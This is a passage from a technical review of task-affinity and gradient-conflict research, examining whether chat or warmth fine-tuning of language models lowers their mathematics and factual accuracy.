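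Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, instead studied what happens when one network learns several tasks at once. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five of the visual tasks. In a small network, edge detection did 35% worse when paired with semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of object it shows) than when trained alone in a network half the size. Segmentation did 3% better when the two were paired. In a network about four times as large, pairing with segmentation made edge detection 28% better.

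Across all pairs, the gains in the two networks were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$). Gains in the small network also did not correlate with the transfer scores from *Taskonomy* ($r = -0.12$). Whether two tasks help each other therefore depends on the network and on whether it learns them together or one after the other. The timing matters for assistants because warmth training usually comes after a model has learned mathematics.

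TAG was meant to avoid training all those networks. It trains one network on all the tasks and averages the affinity scores over the run. For a group of three tasks, the score onto task $a$ is the average of the scores from $b$ and $c$. The algorithm then searches for the division into groups with the highest total affinity, and the developer trains one network per group. On five *Taskonomy* tasks, the chosen groups had a 10% lower test loss than a single network for all five, and TAG found them 11.6 times faster than Standley's method. Grouping by the cosine of the gradients did as well as TAG on those tasks but worse on a dataset of face photographs.

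On the face data, they also used the scores to pick a training partner for each of nine attributes. The pick beat a random partner for seven attributes and was the best available for two, but for one attribute it was the worst. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from the chosen partners and the best possible gains, but it falls to about 0.63 without one attribute that gained far more than the rest.

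The theory behind the method is also limited. Fifty and colleagues construct a case with quadratic losses in which the partner with the higher affinity leaves the target with a higher loss. They prove that this cannot happen if the target's loss is convex, the gradients are equally long and the less helpful partner's gradient has a low enough cosine with the target's. If the curvature varies by a factor of two, the cosine must be below $-0.75$ even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. That would be an unusually severe conflict, although they call their assumptions mild.

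Affinity scores changed during training, and scores from only the first quarter of the run produced worse task groups than scores from the whole run. The best groups also depended on the training settings. At the original learning rate, the groups that had worked best at twice that rate were 1% to 3% less accurate than the best groups.

### Estimating many combinations without retraining

With 100 tasks there are 4,950 pairs, and training a model on each is out of the question for most developers. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, replaced nearly all of that training with a simple regression. They first train a base model with parameters $\theta^*$ on every task. Further training on a subset of the tasks usually moves the parameters only a little, to some $W$, so the new model's output on an example is close to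 a straight-line extrapolation:

$$f_W(x,y) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x,y) + \nabla f_{\theta^*}(x,y)^{\top}(W - \theta^*).$$

The method computes the gradient for each example only once. The unknown $W$ enters the formula linearly, so finding the best $W$ for any subset is a logistic regression with the gradients as input features. To keep the regression small, the method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it, in one experiment from 683,370 numbers to 200. It then estimates each task's performance in 2,000 random subsets of ten tasks, and defines the affinity of two tasks as the average result over the subsets that contain both.

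In a test on 100 labelling tasks for a network of YouTube users, the estimates came within a "distance" of 2.7% of the scores from full training, using about 3% of the computation. However, this distance is a ratio of squared norms, so the typical error is its square root, or about 16% of the typical score. The scores are also test results, not gains, so an error of that size could hide the difference between a good partner task and a bad one. The error seems to have done little harm in practice, since groups chosen from the estimates performed about as well as those chosen by methods that needed much more computation.

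Li and colleagues also tested the estimate on a language model, T5-Base, where its error was below 3% on the same measure and it needed about a fortieth of the computation. The 100 tasks were different instructions for the same text-classification dataset, so they were far more alike than sympathetic conversation and algebra are. The straight-line approximation also gets worse as the parameters move further. It was still good for T5 after the parameters moved by 10% of their norm, but a developer would have to check it again for a long fine-tuning run on social dispositions.

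### How well the scores predict real gains

Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *It's a Match!*, compared six affinity scores with the real gains from joint training on all ten pairs of the five visual tasks that Standley used. Across all pairs, the correlation with the gains was $-0.02$ for TAG's score and $-0.08$ for the cosine of the gradients. For single target tasks, the correlation for TAG's score ranged from $-0.66$ for edge detection to 0.97 for depth, though each figure rests on only four possible partners. TAG's score did not rank the best partner first for any of the five tasks. Training alongside surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) improved edge detection by 78%, but the score ranked keypoint detection highest, and that pairing made edge detection 9% worse.

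Label injection was the best of the six scores, with a correlation of 0.47. It measures how much a network learning one task improves when given the correct answer to another task as an extra input. It correctly identified the best partner for four out of five tasks. Unlike TAG's score, it requires training a separate network for every ordered pair of tasks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success that Fifty and colleagues reported, but the two studies tested somewhat different things. A score can pick decent groups without ranking every pair correctly. The nine face attributes were also similar yes-or-no questions, while the benchmark used different kinds of visual tasks. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that averaged pairwise scores vary little from one run to the next, but that group predictions built from them are biased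 because they leave out non-linear interactions. Random variation between runs is therefore probably not the main problem, and repeating the measurement would not remove the bias.

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) offer another explanation, arguing that gradients reveal how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. All their tasks are molecular, such as predicting a compound's toxicity or side effects. Across 27 side effects recorded for the same 1,427 compounds, the cosine between two tasks' gradients correlated strongly with how often the side effects occurred together ($r = 0.94$). When they split the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise below 30% overlap and consistently strong above 40%.

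Gradients can still be informative about whether warmth training will make a model worse at mathematics, even though warm conversations and algebra problems share no examples and so fall below Zhang and Cheng's 30% overlap threshold. Zhang and Cheng wanted to recover a relationship between two properties of the same molecule, and differences in the data can obscure it. A developer cares about damage to mathematics whatever its source, and the first-order formula for the change in loss holds whether or not the two batches share inputs. But without shared examples, a negative score could come from the warmth or simply from training on chat. The threshold also comes from experiments on molecules, and even there a panel of 21 protein targets with about 20% average overlap gave a correlation of 0.67, which Zhang and Cheng attribute to the pairs with more overlap.

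### Tests on language models

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between reasoning in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They trained one language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from each domain, and did not train any social disposition. They compared accuracy after full training runs and did not calculate affinity scores, so their results show what a good affinity score would have to predict.

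Transfer from training on a single domain was very uneven. Logic training raised accuracy on mathematics by 24 percentage points, almost as much as mathematics training did (26 points), while mathematics training raised accuracy on logic by only 9 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reasoning practice helped it use what it had learned.

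They then trained the model on two domains in succession. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| That domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 | – |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 | – |
| Logic, then science | – | 38.1 | 83.0 |
| Science, then logic | – | 37.5 | 80.5 |

Science accuracy fell the most, dropping 13 points when the model trained on mathematics after science, but it rose slightly when mathematics came first. Logic accuracy fell when logic was combined with science in either order. Combining mathematics with puzzles lowered mathematics accuracy by 3 to 4 points and hardly changed puzzle accuracy. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic left logic accuracy at 64%, while mixing all three from the start brought it to 95%. The smaller differences may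 not be reliable, because the study gives two accuracies for the model trained only on logic, 98% in one comparison and 88% in another.

The science results show that an affinity score measured at the start of training can mislead. In the untrained base model, mathematics practice raised science accuracy from 11% to 20%, so an early score would probably have been positive. Once the model had learned science, the same kind of practice seriously damaged its science performance. For an assistant, this means measuring affinity in the model that will receive the social training, after it has learned to reason.

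Wu (2026) tested such early measurements in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, using a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, five mathematics subjects and two kinds of programming. Wu briefly trained a fresh LoRA adapter on each subject, recorded how accuracy changed on all seven, and used the results to decide which subjects should share an adapter. The measurements predicted that this grouping would score 2.0 percentage points higher than grouping the subjects by their labels. In the actual training run, it scored 2.4 points lower than the label grouping and no better than a grouping that used no information. Each early measurement used only 80 problems per subject, and none of the effects between subjects held up clearly in both repetitions.

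Measuring transfer over complete training runs works better. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Mistral models 751 times on mixtures of eight question types, most of them about neuroscience papers. They used the resulting accuracies to estimate how much training on each type helped or hurt the others. Training on definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points relative to training on an average type, while training on those questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. They then predicted the effects of eight changes to the mixture before training on them. Their average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 points if they had assumed that the mixture made no difference.

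The estimates agreed well across model sizes and between the two model families. They agreed poorly with estimates from a second set of texts, on cancer treatment, but that set was also much smaller. Choosing question types by their similarity to the target did worse, since a similar type can still do harm. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) found, over 309 fine-tuning tasks, that the similarity of the parameter changes from two tasks is a poor guide to how the tasks are related. So even if two goals look unrelated, as kindness and algebra do, combining them may still do harm.

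### A score for warmth and mathematics

A one-step score for the effect of warmth on mathematics would require taking a training step on a batch of warm replies and measuring the loss on a batch of worked solutions. *ChemOPD* (2026), a study of chemical reasoning, already does something close to this for language-model fine-tuning. It uses separate sets of examples for the training gradient and the target loss, and averages the loss over the tokens of the assistant's reply.

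Loss on the worked solutions is an imperfect proxy for the ability to solve problems. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar proxy for general ability because benchmark scores take a lot of compute and often have no gradient. TAG doesn't need a gradient for the target, so it could in principle use accuracy, but one small step would change too few answers to measure. The loss changes smoothly, so it can register a small step, but a model can get slightly worse at predicting a textbook's wording and still solve the problem.

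The score would also need a control, for the reason that Zhang and Cheng's result suggests. Let $g_w$ be the gradient from warm replies and $g_n$ the gradient from neutral replies to the same messages. The effect of tone alone is then

$$Z_{w\to m} - Z_{n\to m} = \frac{L_m(\theta - \eta g_n) - L_m(\theta - \eta g_w)}{L_m(\theta)}.$$

Suppose the mathematics loss starts at 0.800 and rises to 0.804 after a warm step and 0.803 after a neutral one. The warm score is $-0.005$, but only a quarter of it comes from the warmth. The rest comes from training on those conversations at all. Because affinities change during training, researchers would have to repeat the measurement at several points in the run.

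No one appears to have published such a score. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned separate copies of three models on warm and neutral versions of the same conversations. On grade-school mathematics, the warm version scored 16 points higher than the neutral one for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 points lower for Qwen3 8B, and 4 points higher for the DeepSeek-R1 model. These are differences in accuracy after a full training run, and they could partly reflect how the models set out their answers. The original Llama scored only 39%, and a system prompt asking for warmth raised that to 65% without any training.

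## Do chat training and mathematics training conflict inside a language model?

The closest measurements of conflict between social training and mathematics come from reinforcement learning on general chat and creative writing. In these experiments, another model scores each reply for overall quality or judges whether it is better than a reference reply. A warm reply may score well, but so may a clear recipe or a vivid short story, so chat training represents general conversational helpfulness and is only a loose proxy for social training. Creative writing is an even looser proxy, because a model can write a good story without any particular attitude to the person who asked for it.

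### Chat and mathematics in turn

Before trying gradient surgery, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on chat and mathematics one after the other, in both orders. They started from the pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on example replies. The mathematics stage used about 8,500 problems and rewarded correct final answers. The chat stage used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and took its rewards from an open reward model. Each stage made two passes through its data.

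| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |

The mathematics score is the average accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH500 (competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 much harder competition problems). The chat score is the average score on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Creative Writing v3, all of which a stronger model grades.

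Chat training lowered mathematics scores only slightly. The model that learned chat first scored 0.9 points below the one trained only on mathematics. (Cai and colleagues put this gap at 1.3 in their text, but their scores give 1.3 for the opposite order.) The whole gap comes from AIME, where the chat-first model got 13 of 120 attempts right and the mathematics-only model got 18. On the two larger tests, the chat-first model did slightly better. When chat came second, accuracy fell by about a point on each of the larger tests and by two attempts on AIME.

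The model that learned mathematics first finished 9.6 points below the chat-only model on chat. This looks far larger than the mathematics loss, but the two scores are in different units. WildBench runs from −100 to 100, and all three chat tests depend on a judge's taste. Most of the loss came from AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 35%, compared with 57% for the chat-only model. On Creative Writing, it scored two points higher.

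The results also changed with longer training. After four passes of chat followed by two of mathematics, the model scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, close to the specialist in each. Extending the mathematics stage to four passes as well lowered the scores to 60.0 and 40.3. Chat training alone seemed to help mathematics, where the score rose from 54.8 after two passes to 58.7 after four. Gaps of a point or two in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of conflict.

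Later training may have lowered mathematics scores partly by disrupting the format of the answers. In early runs, Cai and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, and the mathematics score dropped sharply once chat training began. The score held up when they also required the model, during the mathematics stage, to put its reasoning and its response between markers in a fixed order. In another run, they trained on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following (obeying checkable requests such as "do not use commas"). Mathematics accuracy fell to 0.9%, while the average on tests of general knowledge and logic was still 35.3%. Such a complete collapse seems more likely to come from answers the grader could not read than from forgotten mathematics, but Cai and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

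Training order mattered more for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 36.0 on mathematics and −0.1 on chat when mathematics training came last, compared with 32.1 on mathematics and 31.0 on chat when chat training came last.

### The entropy account

Cai and colleagues explain the effect of order by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy is

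$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99%–1% split gives 0.06. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time.

Mathematics training usually lowered entropy, and chat training raised it. After mathematics training, the model had lower entropy on chat prompts than a model trained only on chat. GRPO, the training algorithm, can only reinforce what appears in at least one of the model's own answers. Cai and colleagues argue that the model improved less because it tried a narrower range of replies, which they call reasoning rigidity. A model trained on chat first has higher entropy when it starts mathematics, and they credit this wider exploration for its better mathematics score.

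It is plausible that low entropy makes the model rigid, but the evidence is a comparison of training curves. Cai and colleagues did not test whether chat improves as usual after a mathematics stage in which entropy is held steady, so low entropy may accompany the rigidity without causing it. The evidence that extra exploration helps mathematics is weaker. The two training orders differ by only 0.4 points in mathematics on Qwen, and the better order also put mathematics last, so more recent practice could explain the difference. The model with extra exploration did no better at mathematics than the model trained only on mathematics.

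If the account is right, a developer who uses reinforcement learning to add a social disposition to a finished reasoning model should find the disposition harder to teach. The account does not predict that the model will lose its mathematical ability. It also does not apply to the warmth experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, who used supervised fine-tuning, which does not require exploration.

### Mixed training and surgery by module

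Cai and colleagues also put chat and mathematics prompts in the same batches and compared the two gradients during training. Their plots show frequent negative cosines and unequal norms. Cai and colleagues don't report the average cosine or the number of steps with conflict, so it is hard to say whether the chat gradient ever outweighed the mathematics gradient enough to make the models worse at mathematics. Each layer of these models has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The conflict varied from one module to another.

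This variation is the reason for performing surgery by module. Suppose a network has two modules, and the inner product of the two gradients is −4 in the first and +3 in the second. The inner product over the whole network is −1, so PCGrad projects the entire gradient, which alters the second module even though the gradients there don't conflict. Surgery by module alters only the first module. If the inner products were −3 and +3, they would sum to zero and PCGrad would do nothing, but surgery by module would still alter the first module. The extra computation took under three minutes in a training run of about 30 hours.

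| Model and method | Mathematics | Chat | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, whole-gradient surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, surgery by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama, plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama, whole-gradient surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama, surgery by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Surgery by module helped chat much more than mathematics. On Qwen, it raised the mathematics average by 1.1 points. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by about as much as accuracy on MATH500 fell, so the gain came from four more correct answers in 120 attempts at AIME. On Llama, the mathematics average fell slightly. Whole-gradient surgery came within a point of surgery by module in overall score on both models and was clearly better for Llama's mathematics.

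The chat gain on Qwen also comes largely from one test, AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 26% to 59%. That rise accounts for two-thirds of the improvement across all tests. On WildBench, the plainly mixed model already scored higher than the chat-only model, so mixing had not damaged chat in general. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task, plain mixing on Qwen scored 49.3 on chat and came within half a point of surgery by module overall (44.6 against 45.0). On Llama, surgery still had a clear advantage with three tasks (32.6 against 27.3).

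They also tried applying the surgery to only part of the network. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing between modules and hold very few parameters, but excluding them sharply lowered performance in both chat and mathematics. When they applied the surgery only to the 1% of modules with the largest gradients, chat improved but mathematics ended barely above the untrained model. Chat may therefore depend on a few modules that are easy to identify by their gradients, while mathematics seems to depend on many.

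### A near-zero cosine and a large loss

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found a much larger drop in mathematics performance. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that already writes out long reasoning, on four domains in turn. The question-answering stage used multiple-choice questions from graduate subjects and rewarded the model for choosing correctly. For creative writing, a larger model judged whether each piece was better than a reference. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems after each stage.

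| Stage | Training steps | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 43.19 |
| Code | 600 | 59.63 |
| Mathematics | 180 | 66.49 |
| Question answering | 300 | 59.90 |
| Creative writing | 135 | 57.66 |
| Mathematics again | 135 | 66.04 |

The question-answering stage, which was not social training, did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 6.6 points. Creative writing lowered it by another 2.2 points but ran for fewer than half as many steps, so the losses per step were not very different. When Ding and colleagues trained a separate copy on creative writing straight after mathematics, accuracy did not fall (66.8 before, 67.2 after). Yet creative writing lowered the score of the original model, which had no added mathematics training, by 3.4 points. These are single runs, and the three results do not show a consistent effect of creative writing.

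The effect of training on question answering also depended on when it was done. It raised the mathematics score from 43 to 55 when applied to the original model, but undid most of the gain from the mathematics stage when applied afterward. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal with science and mathematics.

Ding and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering over the whole model, and it stayed near zero throughout training. They conclude that global gradient conflict cannot fully explain the damage to mathematics. However, they measured the cosine while training on all four domains together, and the 6.6-point loss occurred when they trained on one domain after another. The jointly trained model finished at 64.80, only two points below a mathematics specialist, so the near-zero cosine comes from a run with little damage. Nobody knows what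 the cosine was in the run where mathematics fell.

Ding and colleagues found consistent conflict in some individual modules and consistent agreement in others, most visibly between mathematics and question answering. Even there the cosines were small. They treated the cosines only as a hint about where to look, and then examined how training had changed the parameters.

### Shared neurons

In each of the four models trained on a single domain, between 77% and 89% of the parameters changed by less than one ten-millionth. Ding and colleagues then compared the tenth of neurons in each layer that each domain changed most. A neuron here is one channel inside the feed-forward module. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, so fewer than a third of the neurons in one set also appeared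 in the other. They call this overlap weak, but two random tenths would have an index of only about 0.05, so some pairs shared considerably more neurons than expected by chance.

The overlap was much greater among the neurons that each domain used most. For mathematics and question answering, the index was 0.515, so they shared about two-thirds of their most active neurons. Creative writing shared fewer than half with any other domain. A small edit made for question answering can therefore disturb mathematics, which uses many of the same neurons, while creative writing relies more on others. This matches the order of the damage, although four domains give very few pairs to generalize from.

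Training on one task can also help another when both change the same neurons. Code and mathematics training tended to push the neurons they both strongly changed in the same direction, and code training raised mathematics scores. The changes from mathematics and question-answering training opposed each other on average in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

Ding and colleagues tested whether these neurons caused the loss in mathematics accuracy by reversing part of the question-answering update, without further training. They scored neurons by how active they were in both domains, how much question-answering training had changed them, and how far that change opposed the earlier one from mathematics training. Reversing the update on the top-scoring 1.3% recovered a fifth of the lost mathematics accuracy, while reversing it on the same number of random neurons recovered none. Reversing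 it on 9.8% of the units, including attention units, recovered 57% of the loss and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points.

This is good evidence that the damage was partly local, but the choice of individual neurons may matter less than the choice of layers. Selecting neurons by activity alone did just as well when the researchers kept the same number of neurons per layer as in the full-score selection. They report no random comparison for the larger reversal, so some of its benefit could come from undoing more of the update.

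### Curvature and quick repair

If the mathematics gradient is close to zero after the mathematics stage, later damage must come mainly from curvature. The second-order formula for the change in loss is only approximate over a long distance, but Ding and colleagues make it exact by averaging the curvature along the path. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$ from the mathematics checkpoint $\theta$, the mathematics loss changes by

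$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta, \qquad \bar{H} = 2\int_0^1 (1-s)\,H(\theta + s\delta)\,ds.$$

Here $g$ is the mathematics gradient at the checkpoint and $\bar{H}$ gives the most weight to the curvature near the start of the path.

At the mathematics checkpoint, the curvature along the part of the update that Ding and colleagues later reversed was 4.5 times that of random directions matched layer by layer, and 7.4 times that of random directions matched only in total size. With a smaller probe, the ratios were about 4 and 5. Training on question answering had therefore moved the model in a direction to which mathematics was unusually sensitive. Halfway through the question-answering stage, most of the difference from random directions had disappeared, and by the end the curvature was negative. Ding and colleagues did not measure the average curvature along the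 whole path, so they have not shown how much of the damage curvature caused.

Curvature could also explain why mathematics performance recovered quickly. If the parameters are displaced along a direction of constant curvature $\kappa$, each step of gradient descent on mathematics with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement by $1 - \alpha\kappa$. After 60 steps, less than 5% of the displacement remains if $\alpha\kappa$ is 0.05, and about 74% remains if it is 0.005. Displacement therefore shrinks fastest in high-curvature directions, where it does the most harm. In the other directions the gradient is small, so the parameters move little. Ding and colleagues prove a more general bound based on the same idea. Their bound assumes positive average curvature along the relevant directions, which they did not check, and plain gradient descent, whereas they trained with an adaptive optimiser.

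Another 135 steps of mathematics training restored the mathematics score to 66.04. The creative writing score fell by about half a point, and the code and question answering scores rose slightly. This refresh was only somewhat shorter than the original 180-step mathematics stage, but most of the recovery came early. A 150-step refresh on all four domains brought the mathematics score back only to 63.5. In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 45 steps were enough, but training on question answering had lowered that model's score by only 0.6 points.

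A company that finds lower mathematics scores after social training could try briefly training the model on mathematics again. Ding and colleagues show that this can restore mathematics performance after training on creative writing, while largely preserving the writing skill. They did not test whether a disposition such as warmth would survive the same retraining.

### Chat as one stage among several

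In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) give a clearer case of chat training lowering mathematics scores. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on mathematics, chat and instruction following. Chat training alone raised the chat score from 37.9 to 45.1 and lowered the mathematics score from 53.5 to 51.6. When chat training came after instruction-following training, the mathematics score fell by more, from 52.7 to 48.1. Mathematics training afterwards raised it to 62.3, slightly above the 61.7 of a model trained only on mathematics, so the earlier chat training did not prevent the model from learning mathematics. When chat training came last instead, the final mathematics score was two points lower.

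Their remedy records the main directions in which the parameters moved during each stage, and does not need gradients from the earlier tasks. In later stages, it multiplies the part of any update that goes against a recorded direction by 0.2 and the part that goes along one by 1.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. An update of −0.5 along an earlier direction becomes −0.1, and +0.5 becomes +0.6. The recorded directions seem to capture what the model learned, since keeping only those parts of a single-domain update preserved 91% of its benefit, while keeping the same number of random directions preserved 5%.

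Used alone, this projection raised the chat score from 42.1 to 43.5 and the mathematics score from 62.3 to 63.5. A better reward model for chat, used without projection, raised the chat score more, to 45.0. Some apparent conflict between goals may therefore come from a poor reward for one of them. Zhang and colleagues trained mathematics last, so the projection protected chat from mathematics training. They did not test whether it could protect mathematics from later chat training, which is the protection a developer would need when making a finished reasoning model friendlier.

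Their results for Qwen2.5 7B should not count as an independent replication of Cai and colleagues. Several scores are identical to the decimal, although the two groups used different training data and partly different tests. For example, both papers report chat scores of 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9, but for opposite training orders, and in two cases under different test names. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Qwen3-4B scores have no such matches, but they also need confirmation from another group.

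*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports the most favourable results for joint training. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, nearly a third of them chat. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. Programmed checks supplied the reward, with no preference reward. On the 2025 AIME, the jointly trained model scored 73.4%, compared with 70.4% for the one trained on mathematics alone. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps instead of 400, but it saw fewer mathematics prompts because they made up only about a quarter of its total.

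The effect of joint training varied by problem, which the average does not show. According to the paper's text, joint training helped on 16 of the 30 problems and hurt on 11, but the listed scores show 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Four large gains add up to more than the net gain across all 30 problems. Accuracy rose from 5% to 55% on one of those four problems and fell from 81% to 58% on one of the other 26.

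Training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 56% to 68%. The prompts came from WildChat, like Cai and colleagues' chat prompts, but had added instructions that a program could check. Training on conversational prompts therefore need not harm mathematical performance, and the reward may matter more than the prompts. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

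Joint training harmed the models' ability to judge whether their own reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer, which ordinary tests do not measure. The average score on this task fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after joint training, while merging the weights of separately trained specialists left it at 82.3. Joint training lowered the score by only about six points on mathematics, but the largest drop was on instruction following, from 72.3 to 27.5.

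### Why the gradient findings differ

Gradients can conflict often during a training run even when their cosine stays near zero. If the cosine drifts between −0.02 and +0.02, for example, they conflict about half the time. Cai and colleagues count the conflicting steps as evidence of interference, while Ding and colleagues would call the same gradients nearly perpendicular. The cosine for the whole model can also be near zero when different modules have cosines of opposite sign, as Ding and colleagues found.

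Noise also moves the measured cosine closer to zero, because it inflates the norms but not, on average, the inner product. If noise makes up 90% of both squared norms, a true cosine of −0.5 will appear as about −0.05. A measured value near zero could therefore come from largely unrelated goals or from a strong conflict measured with a lot of noise. Splitting the batches, as Wu and colleagues did to estimate norms, would help distinguish these cases.

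The studies also measured different things. Cai and colleagues compared mathematics with chat in pretrained models that were still learning to set out an answer. Ding and colleagues found a near-zero cosine between mathematics and multiple-choice questions in a model that could already reason at length. In both studies the gradients came from joint training, so a cosine that shows little conflict is weak evidence of how much a model's mathematics will decline when a developer adds chat or warmth training at the end.

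It is unknown how much of this applies to frontier models, the most capable ones in use. All the models here have four to eight billion parameters, and no frontier developer appears to have published comparable gradient measurements. Standley and colleagues found that the gains from pairing visual tasks in a small network were almost unrelated to those in a larger one, so the effects in frontier models could differ in both size and sign. Developers of much larger open models have used both approaches. *To Mix or To Merge* lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as trained on mixed tasks, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as combinations of separately trained specialists.

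## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

General chat is only a loose proxy for warmth, so the gradient studies cannot show what happens when a developer trains warmth itself. The main evidence comes from an experiment and a reply to it. In the experiment, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more factual errors. In the reply, released in October, Shi and colleagues found that training on the same kind of conversations without any added warmth reduced accuracy about as much. Neither group measured gradients, so the results show how the models' answers changed but not whether warmth and accuracy conflicted as goals inside the network.

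### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They drew equally on six kinds of conversation, including factual questions, creative requests and refusals by ChatGPT, so that training would not favour one kind of task or teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the style of a close friend, with informal language, reassurance and frequent use of "we". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They tested each model after two passes through the data, because its warmth had levelled off by then.

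They measured warmth with a score based on GPT-2, a small and much older language model. In simplified form, the score for a reply $y$ is

$$W(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{"My friend said"})}{p(y \mid \text{"The stranger said"})}.$$

A reply gets a high warmth score if GPT-2 rates it as more likely to come from a friend than from a stranger. The score is crude. Shi and colleagues found that it matched human judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs. It may also favour short replies, and Ibrahim's warm models wrote shorter replies than the original models. However, human raters also found the trained models warmer, so the training probably did make them warmer.

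The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. They reworded the medical questions as a user might ask them, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers and accepted any that contained the correct information somewhere.

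### How much accuracy fell

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. To get an overall figure, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which allows for differences between the tasks and between the models:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{warm}} + \beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{model}}.$$

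The estimated effect of warmth training was 0.427 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.5. A model that gets 20% of questions wrong before warmth training would get about 28% wrong after it. Across all the models and tasks, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the question. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user was sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

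These averages are all below the middle of the range in the abstract, which reports "substantially higher error rates (+10 to +30 percentage points)", because the results vary between models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, breaks the results down by model and type of message. The table gives the rise in error rate, in percentage points, for four of the eighteen message types.

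| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The largest rise for any combination of model and message type was 27.5 points. About a third of the combinations rose by more than 10 points, and nearly all of those came from Mistral Small and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst cases. A typical rise was 5 to 10 points, and GPT-4o's rises were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

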